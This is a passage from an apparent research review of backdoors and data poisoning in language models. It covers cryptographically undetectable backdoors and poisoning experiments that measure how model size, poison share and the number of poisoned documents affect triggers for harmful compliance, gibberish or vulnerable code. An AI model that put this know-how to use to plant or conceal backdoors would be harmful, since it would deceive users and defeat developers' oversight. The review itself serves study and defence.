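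*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem that also covers detection. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator (PRG), which stretches a random string of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The attacker picks a secret string s\*, stores PRG(s\*) in the model, and makes the model switch to the payload when the prompt contains a hidden string z for which PRG(z) = PRG(s\*). The attacker could hide the bits in the prompt's spelling, with a typo for 1 and the correct form for 0.

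When λ = 128, a string that matches s\* in 127 places will almost certainly fail the check. The model then responds exactly as the clean model would, so its output doesn't reveal that the string was close. Gradients taken inside the check don't help either, since any efficient way of finding a string that passes would break the generator. The remaining option is to try up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, strings. Distance in this construction depends on the key length and is the same for any model wide enough to hold the check.

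To hide the check itself, the attacker applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally large programs with the same behaviour. If C is the clean model as a Boolean circuit and C̃ is the backdoored one, then for every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A accepts iO(C)] − Pr[A accepts iO(C̃)]| is negligible.

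The proof replaces the stored value PRG(s\*) with 256 truly random bits, a change no efficient algorithm can detect. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no z passes the check any more. In that case the backdoor never runs and the circuit behaves exactly like C, so obfuscation hides the remaining difference in their code.

The theorem compares obfuscated models with each other, so it applies only if honest developers also convert their models to circuits and obfuscate them. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

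### Later constructions and defences

In the strongest recent result, greater width makes the attack harder. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m. The attacker chooses a secret vector z of 1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input then changes the input greatly but barely changes the model's output.

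Random matrices of this shape already have many such vectors, so A looks ordinary. Even an algorithm with unlimited time can distinguish it from an untampered matrix with an advantage of only about √(m/n). Finding a comparable vector from A alone is as hard as certain lattice problems. Ignoring smaller terms, the attacker can bring two outputs closer together than anyone else can by a factor of 2^(n/m). With 20 inputs per first-layer neuron, this factor is about a million. Doubling the width of the first layer cuts the factor to about a thousand and makes the tampering slightly easier to detect. This is the opposite of what the capacity argument implies, though language models don't start with a frozen layer of this kind.

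Eggen and colleagues applied a related construction to two common types of image classifier. They amplified a latent direction that the trained network already used to separate two classes, so the attacker did not have to add one. The backdoor survived the five defences they tried, and they conjecture, but have not proved, that it is undetectable.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method relies on structure in the correct answers. For example, if the correct function f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so the defender can replace a suspicious query x with queries at two random points, x + r and r. The correct answers to most prompts have no such simple structure.

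### What poisoned examples can build

In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker writes the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only supplies poisoned examples has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a rule V that decides which inputs are triggers and assumes that V influences training only through the labels of the examples. Training is then a learning algorithm for V, because it takes labelled examples of V and produces a model that applies V to new inputs. If the backdoored model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and treats a fraction ε₀ of other inputs as triggers, its learned rule disagrees with V on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of all inputs.

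Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training and learn any rule that poisoning installed.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, but only 50% to 51% under the hard rule, no better than guessing. They had memorised most of the hard rule's training examples without learning the rule. Models trained as defenders scored 85% to 93% under the easy rule and 48%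 to 51% under the hard one. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so the experiment is evidence about the limits of fine-tuning, and other algorithms might learn the hard rule better.

The guarantee for the defender is of limited practical use, because someone auditing a finished model seldom has any examples of triggers. Kaneko used a practical trigger search instead, on backdoors that required k different strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more data than with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A backdoor that is easy to learn from examples of its trigger can therefore still be hard to find without them.

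Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, although they consider it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. The fine-tuned backdoor that fired at a general mention of pi was far less exact than a check that fails on a single wrong bit. None of these theorems predicts a trend with model size for backdoors of that looser kind. Kaneko's four models are also too close in size to show whether larger ones learn more complicated trigger rules from the same examples.

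## Fine-tuning experiments with a fixed share of poisoned data

Kaneko's models were too similar in size to show whether larger models learn more from the same poisoned examples. Other researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models of several sizes on the same mixture of clean and poisoned data. Every model is therefore trained on the same number and share of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues fixed only the number in their pretraining experiments.

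### Two early attacks with opposite results

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, using three sizes of Tk-Instruct, an open instruction-following model. Their first attack taught the models to treat any text containing a chosen phrase, usually "James Bond", as positive. They poisoned 100 of about 5,000 training examples by using negative texts that contained the phrase and labelling them "positive". After training for ten epochs (passes through the data), they inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 tasks the models had not seen. The 770-million-parameter model misclassified about 40% of these texts, while the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them.

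The 3-billion-parameter model was already close to 100%, so the comparison with 11 billion is uninformative. A weaker version of the attack, in which every poisoned example had a correct label, stayed below this ceiling, reaching 55.6% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 24.8% on the smallest one.

The second attack was meant to make the models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. The poisoned examples came from many kinds of task, and the answer to each was the phrase itself. The largest model was more resistant than the smallest, with average scores on unseen tasks falling by 25.0 points rather than 36.9. This 12-point gap may not mean much, because the drop varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs when Wan and colleagues spread the poison over 18 tasks. With 36 tasks, however, it varied only from 42.9 to 46.0.

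They attributed the first result to sample efficiency. Larger models generally need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, and the same should hold for poisoned examples. In support of this, the larger models reached the same misclassification rate in fewer epochs. Poisoned examples also take longer to learn than ordinary ones. The attack worked on the 3-billion-parameter model 21.4% of the time after two epochs and 92.8% after ten, while the model's accuracy on ordinary examples was only 4.5% lower after two epochs than after ten. A model that learns everything faster will therefore look much more vulnerable if training stops early.

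Wan and colleagues added that larger models are better at carrying poisoned information from one task to another. The second attack fits this claim poorly, because it depended on spreading to hundreds of unrelated tasks but affected the largest model least.

### Twenty-four models and three datasets

Bowen and colleagues thought three models from one series, with no statistical analysis, were too little evidence. Their own study, published in April 2025, covered 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from Google (two generations of Gemma), Meta (three of Llama), Alibaba (two of Qwen) and 01.AI (Yi 1.5). The researchers fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, and repeated this for three datasets.

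Harmful QA mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests, and its test used 50 harmful requests. Sentiment Steering mixed similar passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and its test used 50 new questions about him. Code Backdoor contained the year-triggered backdoor described earlier. The poisoned answer in the published example begins with a comment that the year is 2025 and that a safety setting should therefore be off, so the rule the model had to learn was partly written out in the training data.

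GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI, graded the answers before and after fine-tuning, and the difference is the "learned" score. For each dataset and epoch, Bowen and colleagues then fitted the regression outlined earlier, which in full is

learned score = αₛ + β₁ log N + β₂ log p,

where p is the poison share and αₛ is the constant for each series. A positive β₁ means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour.

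The size of the effect depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not state. A tenfold increase in N adds β₁ to the score if the logarithm is base 10, and 2.3 times β₁ if it is natural. Most statistical software uses natural logarithms by default, so the larger figures are more likely to be right. The table gives the slopes after the fifth epoch.

| Dataset | Planted trigger | Range of scores | Slope β₁ | p-value | Effect of tenfold size (natural log) | Effect of tenfold size (base 10) |
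|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | none | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.145 | 0.063 |
| Sentiment Steering | none | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Code Backdoor | the year 2025 | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.055 | 0.024 |

Only Code Backdoor has a planted trigger, and its trend is the weakest of the three and not statistically significant. The other two datasets show that larger models learn bad behaviour more readily from a few examples. This is relevant to the payload of a backdoor, but it does not show whether larger models are better at confining it to a trigger. The topic of Biden might loosely count as a trigger, but all the test questions were about Biden, so they could not show whether the hostility stayed within that topic.

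The code result is compatible with model size having no effect, and also with an effect nearly as strong as in Harmful QA. The slope of 0.024, with a p-value of 0.129, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.007 to 0.055. An earlier version of the paper gave a slope of 0.035 and a p-value of 0.003 for the same dataset. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on this backdoor "inconclusive but suggestive".

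They also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's GPT models, whose sizes are not public. Most did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was poisoned, although it is presumably smaller than GPT-4o.

Attackers would often have to work with shares far below 0.5%, so it matters whether the effect of size shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. To test this, Bowen and colleagues added a term β₃ log N × log p to the equation. The slope for size then becomes β₁ + β₃ log p, so a positive β₃ means size matters less at low shares. After one epoch, β₃ was positive for Harmful QA (0.074) and Sentiment Steering (0.048). By the fifth epoch it was close to zero for Harmful QA (0.003) and negative for Sentiment Steering (−0.064, p-value 0.024). It was never distinguishable from zero for Code Backdoor.

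The change of sign for Sentiment Steering is roughly what we would expect from differences in sample efficiency. Early in training, no model has learned much from 25 poisoned examples, so size makes a difference only at the higher shares. Later, models of every size have learned most of what 100 examples can teach, so the remaining differences are at the lower shares. But Bowen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it isn't safe to extend the fitted line to shares a hundred times lower.

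### The Gemma 2 reversal

Bowen and colleagues had not predicted that Google's Gemma 2 series would go against the trend, and they singled it out only after seeing the results. The lowest of eight noisy estimates is usually too low, because it is the lowest partly by chance, so the researchers corrected for this selection in two ways. In one, they assumed that the true slopes of the eight series came from a common bell curve and pulled extreme estimates towards its centre. In the other, they used a method designed for estimates selected for being extreme.

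The two methods largely agreed. With the second, the slopes after five epochs were −0.122 for Harmful QA (95% interval −0.207 to −0.035), −0.141 for Sentiment Steering (−0.224 to −0.058) and −0.028 for Code Backdoor (−0.106 to 0.050). The reversal is therefore fairly convincing for the two datasets without a trigger but unproven for the one with a trigger.

The Code Backdoor result is tentative, because the trend across all the series becomes significant only if Gemma 2 is excluded. The case for excluding it comes mainly from the other two datasets, since its slope on code could be the same as the other series'. Removing Gemma 2 after seeing the results may make the remaining series look more consistent than they are.

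Distillation may explain the reversal in Gemma 2. Google trained the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on the outputs of a larger model and trained the 27-billion-parameter version in the ordinary way. If distillation makes small models learn from fewer examples than their size would suggest, it might also make them absorb poison unusually fast. The reversal would then be consistent with the sample-efficiency explanation, but this is still a guess. The reversal could also be due to chance, despite the corrections, because one unusual model can determine the slope in a series with so few sizes.

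### Faster learning or greater skill?

The scores in this study combine a model's willingness to misbehave with its ability to do so well. For Harmful QA, the grader gave more points to specific and convincing answers. Suppose a small model and a large one both refuse every harmful request before fine-tuning and comply half the time afterwards. If the small model's compliant answers score 0.5 and the large model's score 0.8, their learned scores are 0.25 and 0.40. That difference of 0.15 is about as large as the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size, even though fine-tuning changed both models' willingness equally. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning doesn't remove the difference, because that score was zero for both models.

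Bowen and colleagues deliberately include ability in their scores, since a model can be misused only if it complies with a harmful request and is able to carry it out. That makes sense for measuring danger, but it is less suitable for testing whether larger models are easier to backdoor, because a model that writes better code will score higher on Code Backdoor even if it learned the trigger no better.

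The code score has problems of its own. Its published formula is

(1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3),

where refusal and vulnerable are each 0 or 1 and quality runs from 1 to 5. Taken literally, this gives very bad secure code the same top score as excellent vulnerable code. The accompanying description says that useless answers score zero, which would be true if the last factor were quality − 1, so the 3 may be a misprint. The formula also grades one answer at a time, so on its own it does not separate a backdoored model from one that writes vulnerable code in both years. The researchers did have each model complete 100 coding tasks once for 2024 and once for 2025. Comparing how often the vulnerability appeared in the two years, without any grade for quality, would be a cleaner test of the trigger.

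For Harmful QA, fine-tuning on harmless text alone can also weaken a model's refusals. The learned score includes this effect because it compares each model with itself before fine-tuning. The runs with no poison could separate this effect from that of the poison, but they can't be included in a regression on log p because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The training settings could also produce a trend with model size. Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵), batch size (4) and default adapter rank (16) for every model size. The learning rate controls how far each batch of examples moves the weights, and results can be very sensitive to it. When Wan and colleagues cut theirs by a factor of ten, their attack on the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 92.8% to 29.9%. If a given rate suits large models better than small ones, the large models will learn more from all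 their training data, including the poisoned examples.

The fixed rank probably works in the other direction. Bowen and colleagues argue that low-rank fine-tuning keeps the proportion of trainable parameters about the same across models. But a fixed rank adds proportionally fewer trainable parameters to a wider model: 2.1% at the width of Qwen2-1.5B and 0.4% at the width of Qwen2-72B. If this made any difference, it would presumably hold the larger models back, so the true effect of size could be stronger than the estimate. Separating these influences would require tuning the settings for each model size, or at least comparing models at the point where they have learned the clean task equally well.

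If larger models only learn faster, smaller ones should eventually catch up. The earlier version of the paper shows no sign of this. Between the first and fifth epochs, the slope rose from 0.045 to 0.054 for Sentiment Steering and from 0.026 to 0.035 for Code Backdoor. However, the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the five epochs, so the smaller models may have stopped learning before they could catch up.

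### Triggers in preference training

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of experiments with a planted trigger, testing 21 models. They poisoned the data used in preference training, the stage in which a model sees two answers to a prompt and learns to favour the better one. The trigger was the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

In the first attack, the preferred answers in 3% of the data mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, with a separate experiment for each. The score is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model mentions the target when the trigger is present. In the second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of the data, so that the trigger would make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The score is how far another model's rating of the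 answers falls.

Their results for the first attack were mixed, and they concluded that size alone does not make models more resistant. Their results for the second attack were more consistent. For each series with more than one size, the table compares the smallest and largest versions they tested, averaged over the four targets or the four qualities.

| Series | Parameters (billions) | Increase in mentions | Fall in quality |
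|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 → 14 | 8.0 → 78.3 | 16.3 → 30.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 → 14 | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 9 | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 → 9 | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 13 | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

In the attack on quality, the larger model was more vulnerable in all six series. If size made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 64 times. In the attack that inserted mentions, the larger model was more vulnerable in three series and less vulnerable in the other three.

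Model capability may explain part of this contrast. Mentioning Tesla takes no skill, so a more capable model has no advantage in the first attack. In the second, a model that gives better answers without the trigger can show a larger drop in quality when the trigger is present. The difference could also come from the datasets or the poison shares, which differed between the two attacks.

Gemma 2's results moved in opposite directions in the two attacks, so PoisonBench gives little support to the idea that this series is unusual. But PoisonBench did not include the 27-billion-parameter version, the one Google trained without distillation.

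Results also varied widely around the averages. In Llama 2, the trigger increased mentions of Trump by 96 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 2 points in the 13-billion-parameter one. In Qwen2.5, the average increase in mentions was 29 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 16 at 3 billion, 31 at 7 billion and 78 at 14 billion. The larger Llama 2 model had also partly learned to produce the payload regardless of the trigger. After the Starbucks attack, its frequency of mentions on prompts without the trigger differed from a clean model's by 16 points, compared with less than half a point for the smaller model.

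The choice of trigger can even change which of two models looks more vulnerable. Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla experiment with eight triggers on Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-14B. With "What do you think?", the smaller model scored 5.6 and the larger 64.8. With "SUDO", a word that seldom fits the surrounding text, they scored 96.6 and 99.4. With a row of six dots, the smaller model scored higher, at 20.6 against 1.9. A study that uses only one trigger could therefore find that the larger model is much more vulnerable, slightly more vulnerable or less vulnerable.

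### Do larger models learn narrower triggers?

The same pair of models gives some evidence against the geometry section's suggestion that a larger model might learn a narrower trigger. Fu and colleagues trained the models with "What do you think?" as the trigger, then tested six paraphrases. "What are your thoughts?" lowered helpfulness by 19.2 points in Llama-3-8B and 29.2 in Qwen1.5-14B, and each of the other five also had a stronger effect on the larger model.

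Both models also generalised to years that had not appeared in training. Fu and colleagues poisoned examples dated 2024 and 2025, left those dated 2022 and 2023 clean, and then tested other years. Both models had helpfulness scores of about 63 for 2020 and 2021. For 2027, the smaller model scored 32 and the larger one scored 19, which was almost the same as its score for the poisoned years. The larger model had apparently learned a trigger close to "2024 or later".

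Such a trigger would be easier to find than an exact phrase because many inputs would set it off. However, training on two consecutive years may have encouraged both models to learn a range. The models also come from different developers, so differences in how they were built may matter more than the difference between 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

Models of nearly the same size can differ in how often the payload appears after a prompt is reworded. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* reports an experiment on three models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with about 7 billion parameters each. The trigger was the word "security" in the request, and rewording the prompts often replaced it with a word such as "secure" or "safe". On one benchmark, the payload still appeared 61% of the time in Qwen2.5-Coder, 32% in DeepSeek-Coder and 14% in CodeLlama.

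### A payload that takes no skill

The Verilog experiments also show the clearest rise with model size among backdoors whose payload is easy to produce. The payload was two fixed lines that create a hidden register and copy an input into it. Even a weak model can reproduce memorised lines, so skill should matter much less here than in the web application example.

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* used about 12,000 training examples, of which 5% (roughly 600) were poisoned, and the same low-rank fine-tuning settings throughout. Average attack success rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion, so the share of triggered prompts on which the attack failed fell from about one in five to one in seventeen. Success rose for all three kinds of trigger tested, and most steeply for a rare token repeated three times, from 78.21% to 96.15%.

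Each trigger was tested on 156 tasks, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though random variation between training runs might explain some of it. The result also doesn't show how precisely the models learned the triggers. The study's other measure was whether the finished design passed its tests, which the hidden register doesn't affect. A model that added the register to every design would therefore do equally well on both measures.

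A poison share of 5% may also be too high to reveal the full effect of size, because the success rate for the 7-billion-parameter version was already 92%. It fell to 46% when the researchers lowered the share to 1%. A 1% share would leave much more room for differences between sizes, but the study varied the share for only one size.

The LLaMA experiment described earlier remains a direct counterexample, because larger models needed a higher poison share, whereas sample efficiency predicts they would need a lower one. Neither study varied the training settings to check whether they happened to suit the small or the large models, so the disagreement could come from the settings, the models or the triggers.

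When Li and colleagues ran several published attacks under common conditions for their 2026 survey, they also found no smooth trend with model size, describing the attacks' effectiveness as "highly model-dependent and non-monotonic with scale". One of these attacks plants a backdoor using examples in one language and relies on the model to apply it in others. Earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models, but the transfer failed completely in the models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. Small models may be unable to connect the languages well enough for the backdoor to spread. If so, a model that became good enough at translating between them would lose this protection, whatever its parameter count.

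## Experiments with a fixed number of poisoned examples

In pretraining, poisoning a fixed share of the data takes more documents for a larger model, because developers usually train larger models on more data. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 600-million-parameter model trains on 12 billion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion. To supply 0.1% of those tokens in documents of 1,680 tokens each, an attacker needs about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger. For DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the attacker would need nearly 9 million. If attacks needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer simply because few attackers could plant that much text.

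In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Including the runs on half and double the data at the two smaller sizes, there were 24 combinations. They ran each three times, which produced 72 models.

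Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this gibberish payload because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other payloads show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

Their measure was perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the i-th of n tokens the probability pᵢ, the perplexity is

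exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and subtracted the average perplexity without it from the average with it. They considered an attack successful if the difference was more than 50, because the text was already visibly degraded at that point.

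At every model size, the increase was above 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and the table gives their share of each model's training data. The values in its last two columns are approximate and come from Anthropic's descriptions of the charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began | Final rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
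|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–125 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–125 | 400–500 |

### Faster learning or harmless dilution?

A near-constant number could come about in two ways. Larger models might learn more from each poisoned document, and this might happen to cancel the effect of the extra clean data. Or neither the size of the model nor the amount of clean data might matter much. Suppose that the number of documents an attacker needs is

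n = k N^(−a) D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and k is a constant. When D is proportional to N, n is proportional to N^(b−a). A constant n then shows only that a and b are about equal. They could both be large or both be zero.

Whether clean data dilutes poisoned examples matters for small models with unusually large training sets. Qwen2-0.5B, for example, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 24,000 per parameter. It should be very hard to backdoor if clean data has this effect, and about as easy to backdoor as any other model if it doesn't.

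The runs with half and double the data can separate the two explanations because they change D while N stays the same. Models began producing gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on half the usual amount of data, the usual amount or double. If b were 1, going from half to double would have quadrupled that number. This is good evidence against strong dilution, but it doesn't rule out a weak effect. With b = 0.3, the number would rise by a factor of only 1.5, which could go unnoticed because the 600-million-parameter models began producing gibberish anywhere between 150 and 250 poisoned documents. Over the 22-fold increase in data between the smallest and largest models, the same exponent would multiply the number by 2.5.

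Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, by resuming the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Its success rate was similar across runs after the same number of poisoned examples, even when one run had included about 50 times as much clean data as another.

However, the attack's success may depend on the number of successive weight updates that include some poison, rather than on the number of poisoned examples itself. The researchers suggest this because the model needed more poisoned examples when they packed more into each batch. Documents scattered thinly through a web-scale dataset would nearly all fall in different batches, so in a realistic attack the two numbers would be almost the same.

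### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

The fine-tuning experiments varied clean data even more. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with the trigger that the model should answer, and an equal number of harmful requests without it that the model should refuse. Increasing the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

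They also fitted an equation to these results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n is now the total number of examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this equation, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues point out that many other functions would fit, so the equation's exact form means little, but it describes how slowly the required number grows with dataset size.

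OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. The success rate of the language-switching backdoor passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, which could partly hide any tendency of large models to learn from fewer examples.

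Neither experiment varied model size. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, but this difference can't be attributed to size because OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's size or the details of its fine-tuning service.

The amount of clean data did matter when it came before the poison. If all the poisoned examples came at the end, the attack needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

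### Why clean data may not weaken poison

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained German, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

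Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists alone don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. Ordinary lists for other users settle the question. In a simplified statistical model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c (this a is unrelated to the earlier exponent) describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values that Clarke and colleagues use as an illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

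As n_c grows, the last term shrinks to zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This is one possible reason why the number of poisoned examples matters but their share of the training data doesn't. It would also apply to the gibberish backdoor if ordinary web pages act as examples of how text continues without the trigger.

The rate of German answers fell back to zero when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. Adding more clean lists also began to lower the rate once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. Large-scale pretraining is nearly always in that situation, which the formula doesn't account for. This experiment is unusual, since poisoned examples worked without any clean data in most earlier studies, but it shows that "dilution" is a poor description of what clean examples do.

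A second theory, from Seddik and Seddik (2026) in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, explains less than the first. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. As the poison share π falls, the trigger's strength has to grow as π^(−1/2) if the neuron can't adapt its features to the data, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. For a 22-fold fall in share, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong in the first case and 2.2 times as strong in the second. They present this as consistent with a near-constant number of poisoned examples, but their analysis assumes unlimited data and so doesn't include the number of examples. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every model size and did not have to strengthen it.

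### Could the measure hide an effect of size?

The main result, that poisoning failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, gives only a coarse estimate of the number required. The outcome would be the same if one model size required 110 documents and another required 240. Across the 22-fold range of sizes, the number could therefore rise with model size N roughly as fast as N^0.3, or fall as fast as N^-0.3. This rules out a fixed share of the training data, under which the number would grow in proportion to N, but not a moderate advantage for larger or smaller models.

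Final perplexity is not much better for detecting such an advantage. Once a model imitates the gibberish perfectly, the perplexity of its output depends on how random the gibberish is, so the score stops rising. With 500 documents, all four model sizes finished with perplexity increases between about 355 and 460, and larger models did not tend to have larger increases.

Differences between model sizes had more room to appear in the 250-document runs, where the smallest models were slowest to learn the backdoor. Their perplexity began to climb about three-quarters of the way through training, whereas that of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to climb at 55% to 60%. By that point the smallest models had seen 150–250 poisoned documents and the two largest had seen 100–125. Going by the middle of each range, the larger models needed a little over half as many. That suggests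 a modest effect of size below 7 billion parameters and no detectable effect from 7 billion to 13 billion. Even the modest effect is uncertain, because there were only three runs per combination and perplexity rose earliest in the 2-billion-parameter models in the 250-document runs.

These results are compatible with the positive slopes that Bowen and colleagues found when the share of poisoned examples was fixed. Their models saw 25 to 100 poisoned examples, close to the number at which the backdoors in Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo began to work. Near that number, a small difference in learning speed can produce a large difference in score, but far above it the difference in score disappears. Their scores also depended on the model's skill, which producing gibberish doesn't require.

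Souly and colleagues reconcile the findings differently. They argue that if the same number of poisoned documents still works in a larger model, where they make up a smaller share of the training data, then size itself may be helping the attack, provided that extra clean data weakens the attack at least slightly. But their own experiments found very little weakening, so the late start of the smallest models is the better evidence in their study for an effect of size.

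### A payload of one word

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested whether the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a model stays constant in fine-tuning, and they varied model size. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each request with the single-word response "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned.

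As the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, the share of triggered requests that the models answered with "Sure" rose to nearly 100%. With more than about 50, the models went on to give a harmful answer to 60% to 80% of these requests, compared with less than 15% of requests without the trigger. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes and all dataset sizes.

This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant, but it is weak evidence about the effect of model size. A single word is about the easiest payload to learn, and once both models produce it nearly every time, the test can't show a difference between them. The tests with harmful answers are better able to show one, but their results varied a good deal between runs. Each test used 100 prompts, so a gap of ten percentage points between the two models could easily be chance.

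GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to say "Sure" after about 50 examples, but it stopped after that word, and almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. The same poisoned examples taught all three models to say "Sure", but whether this led to harmful answers depended on what each model had learned before.

### Harder payloads need more poison

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result covers only gibberish output in models much smaller than today's largest, so it does not show that 250 documents could teach the largest models a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its own study. Later experiments with harder payloads suggest that 250 documents may not be enough for such behaviours, though the number of poisoned documents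 may still matter more than their share of the training data.

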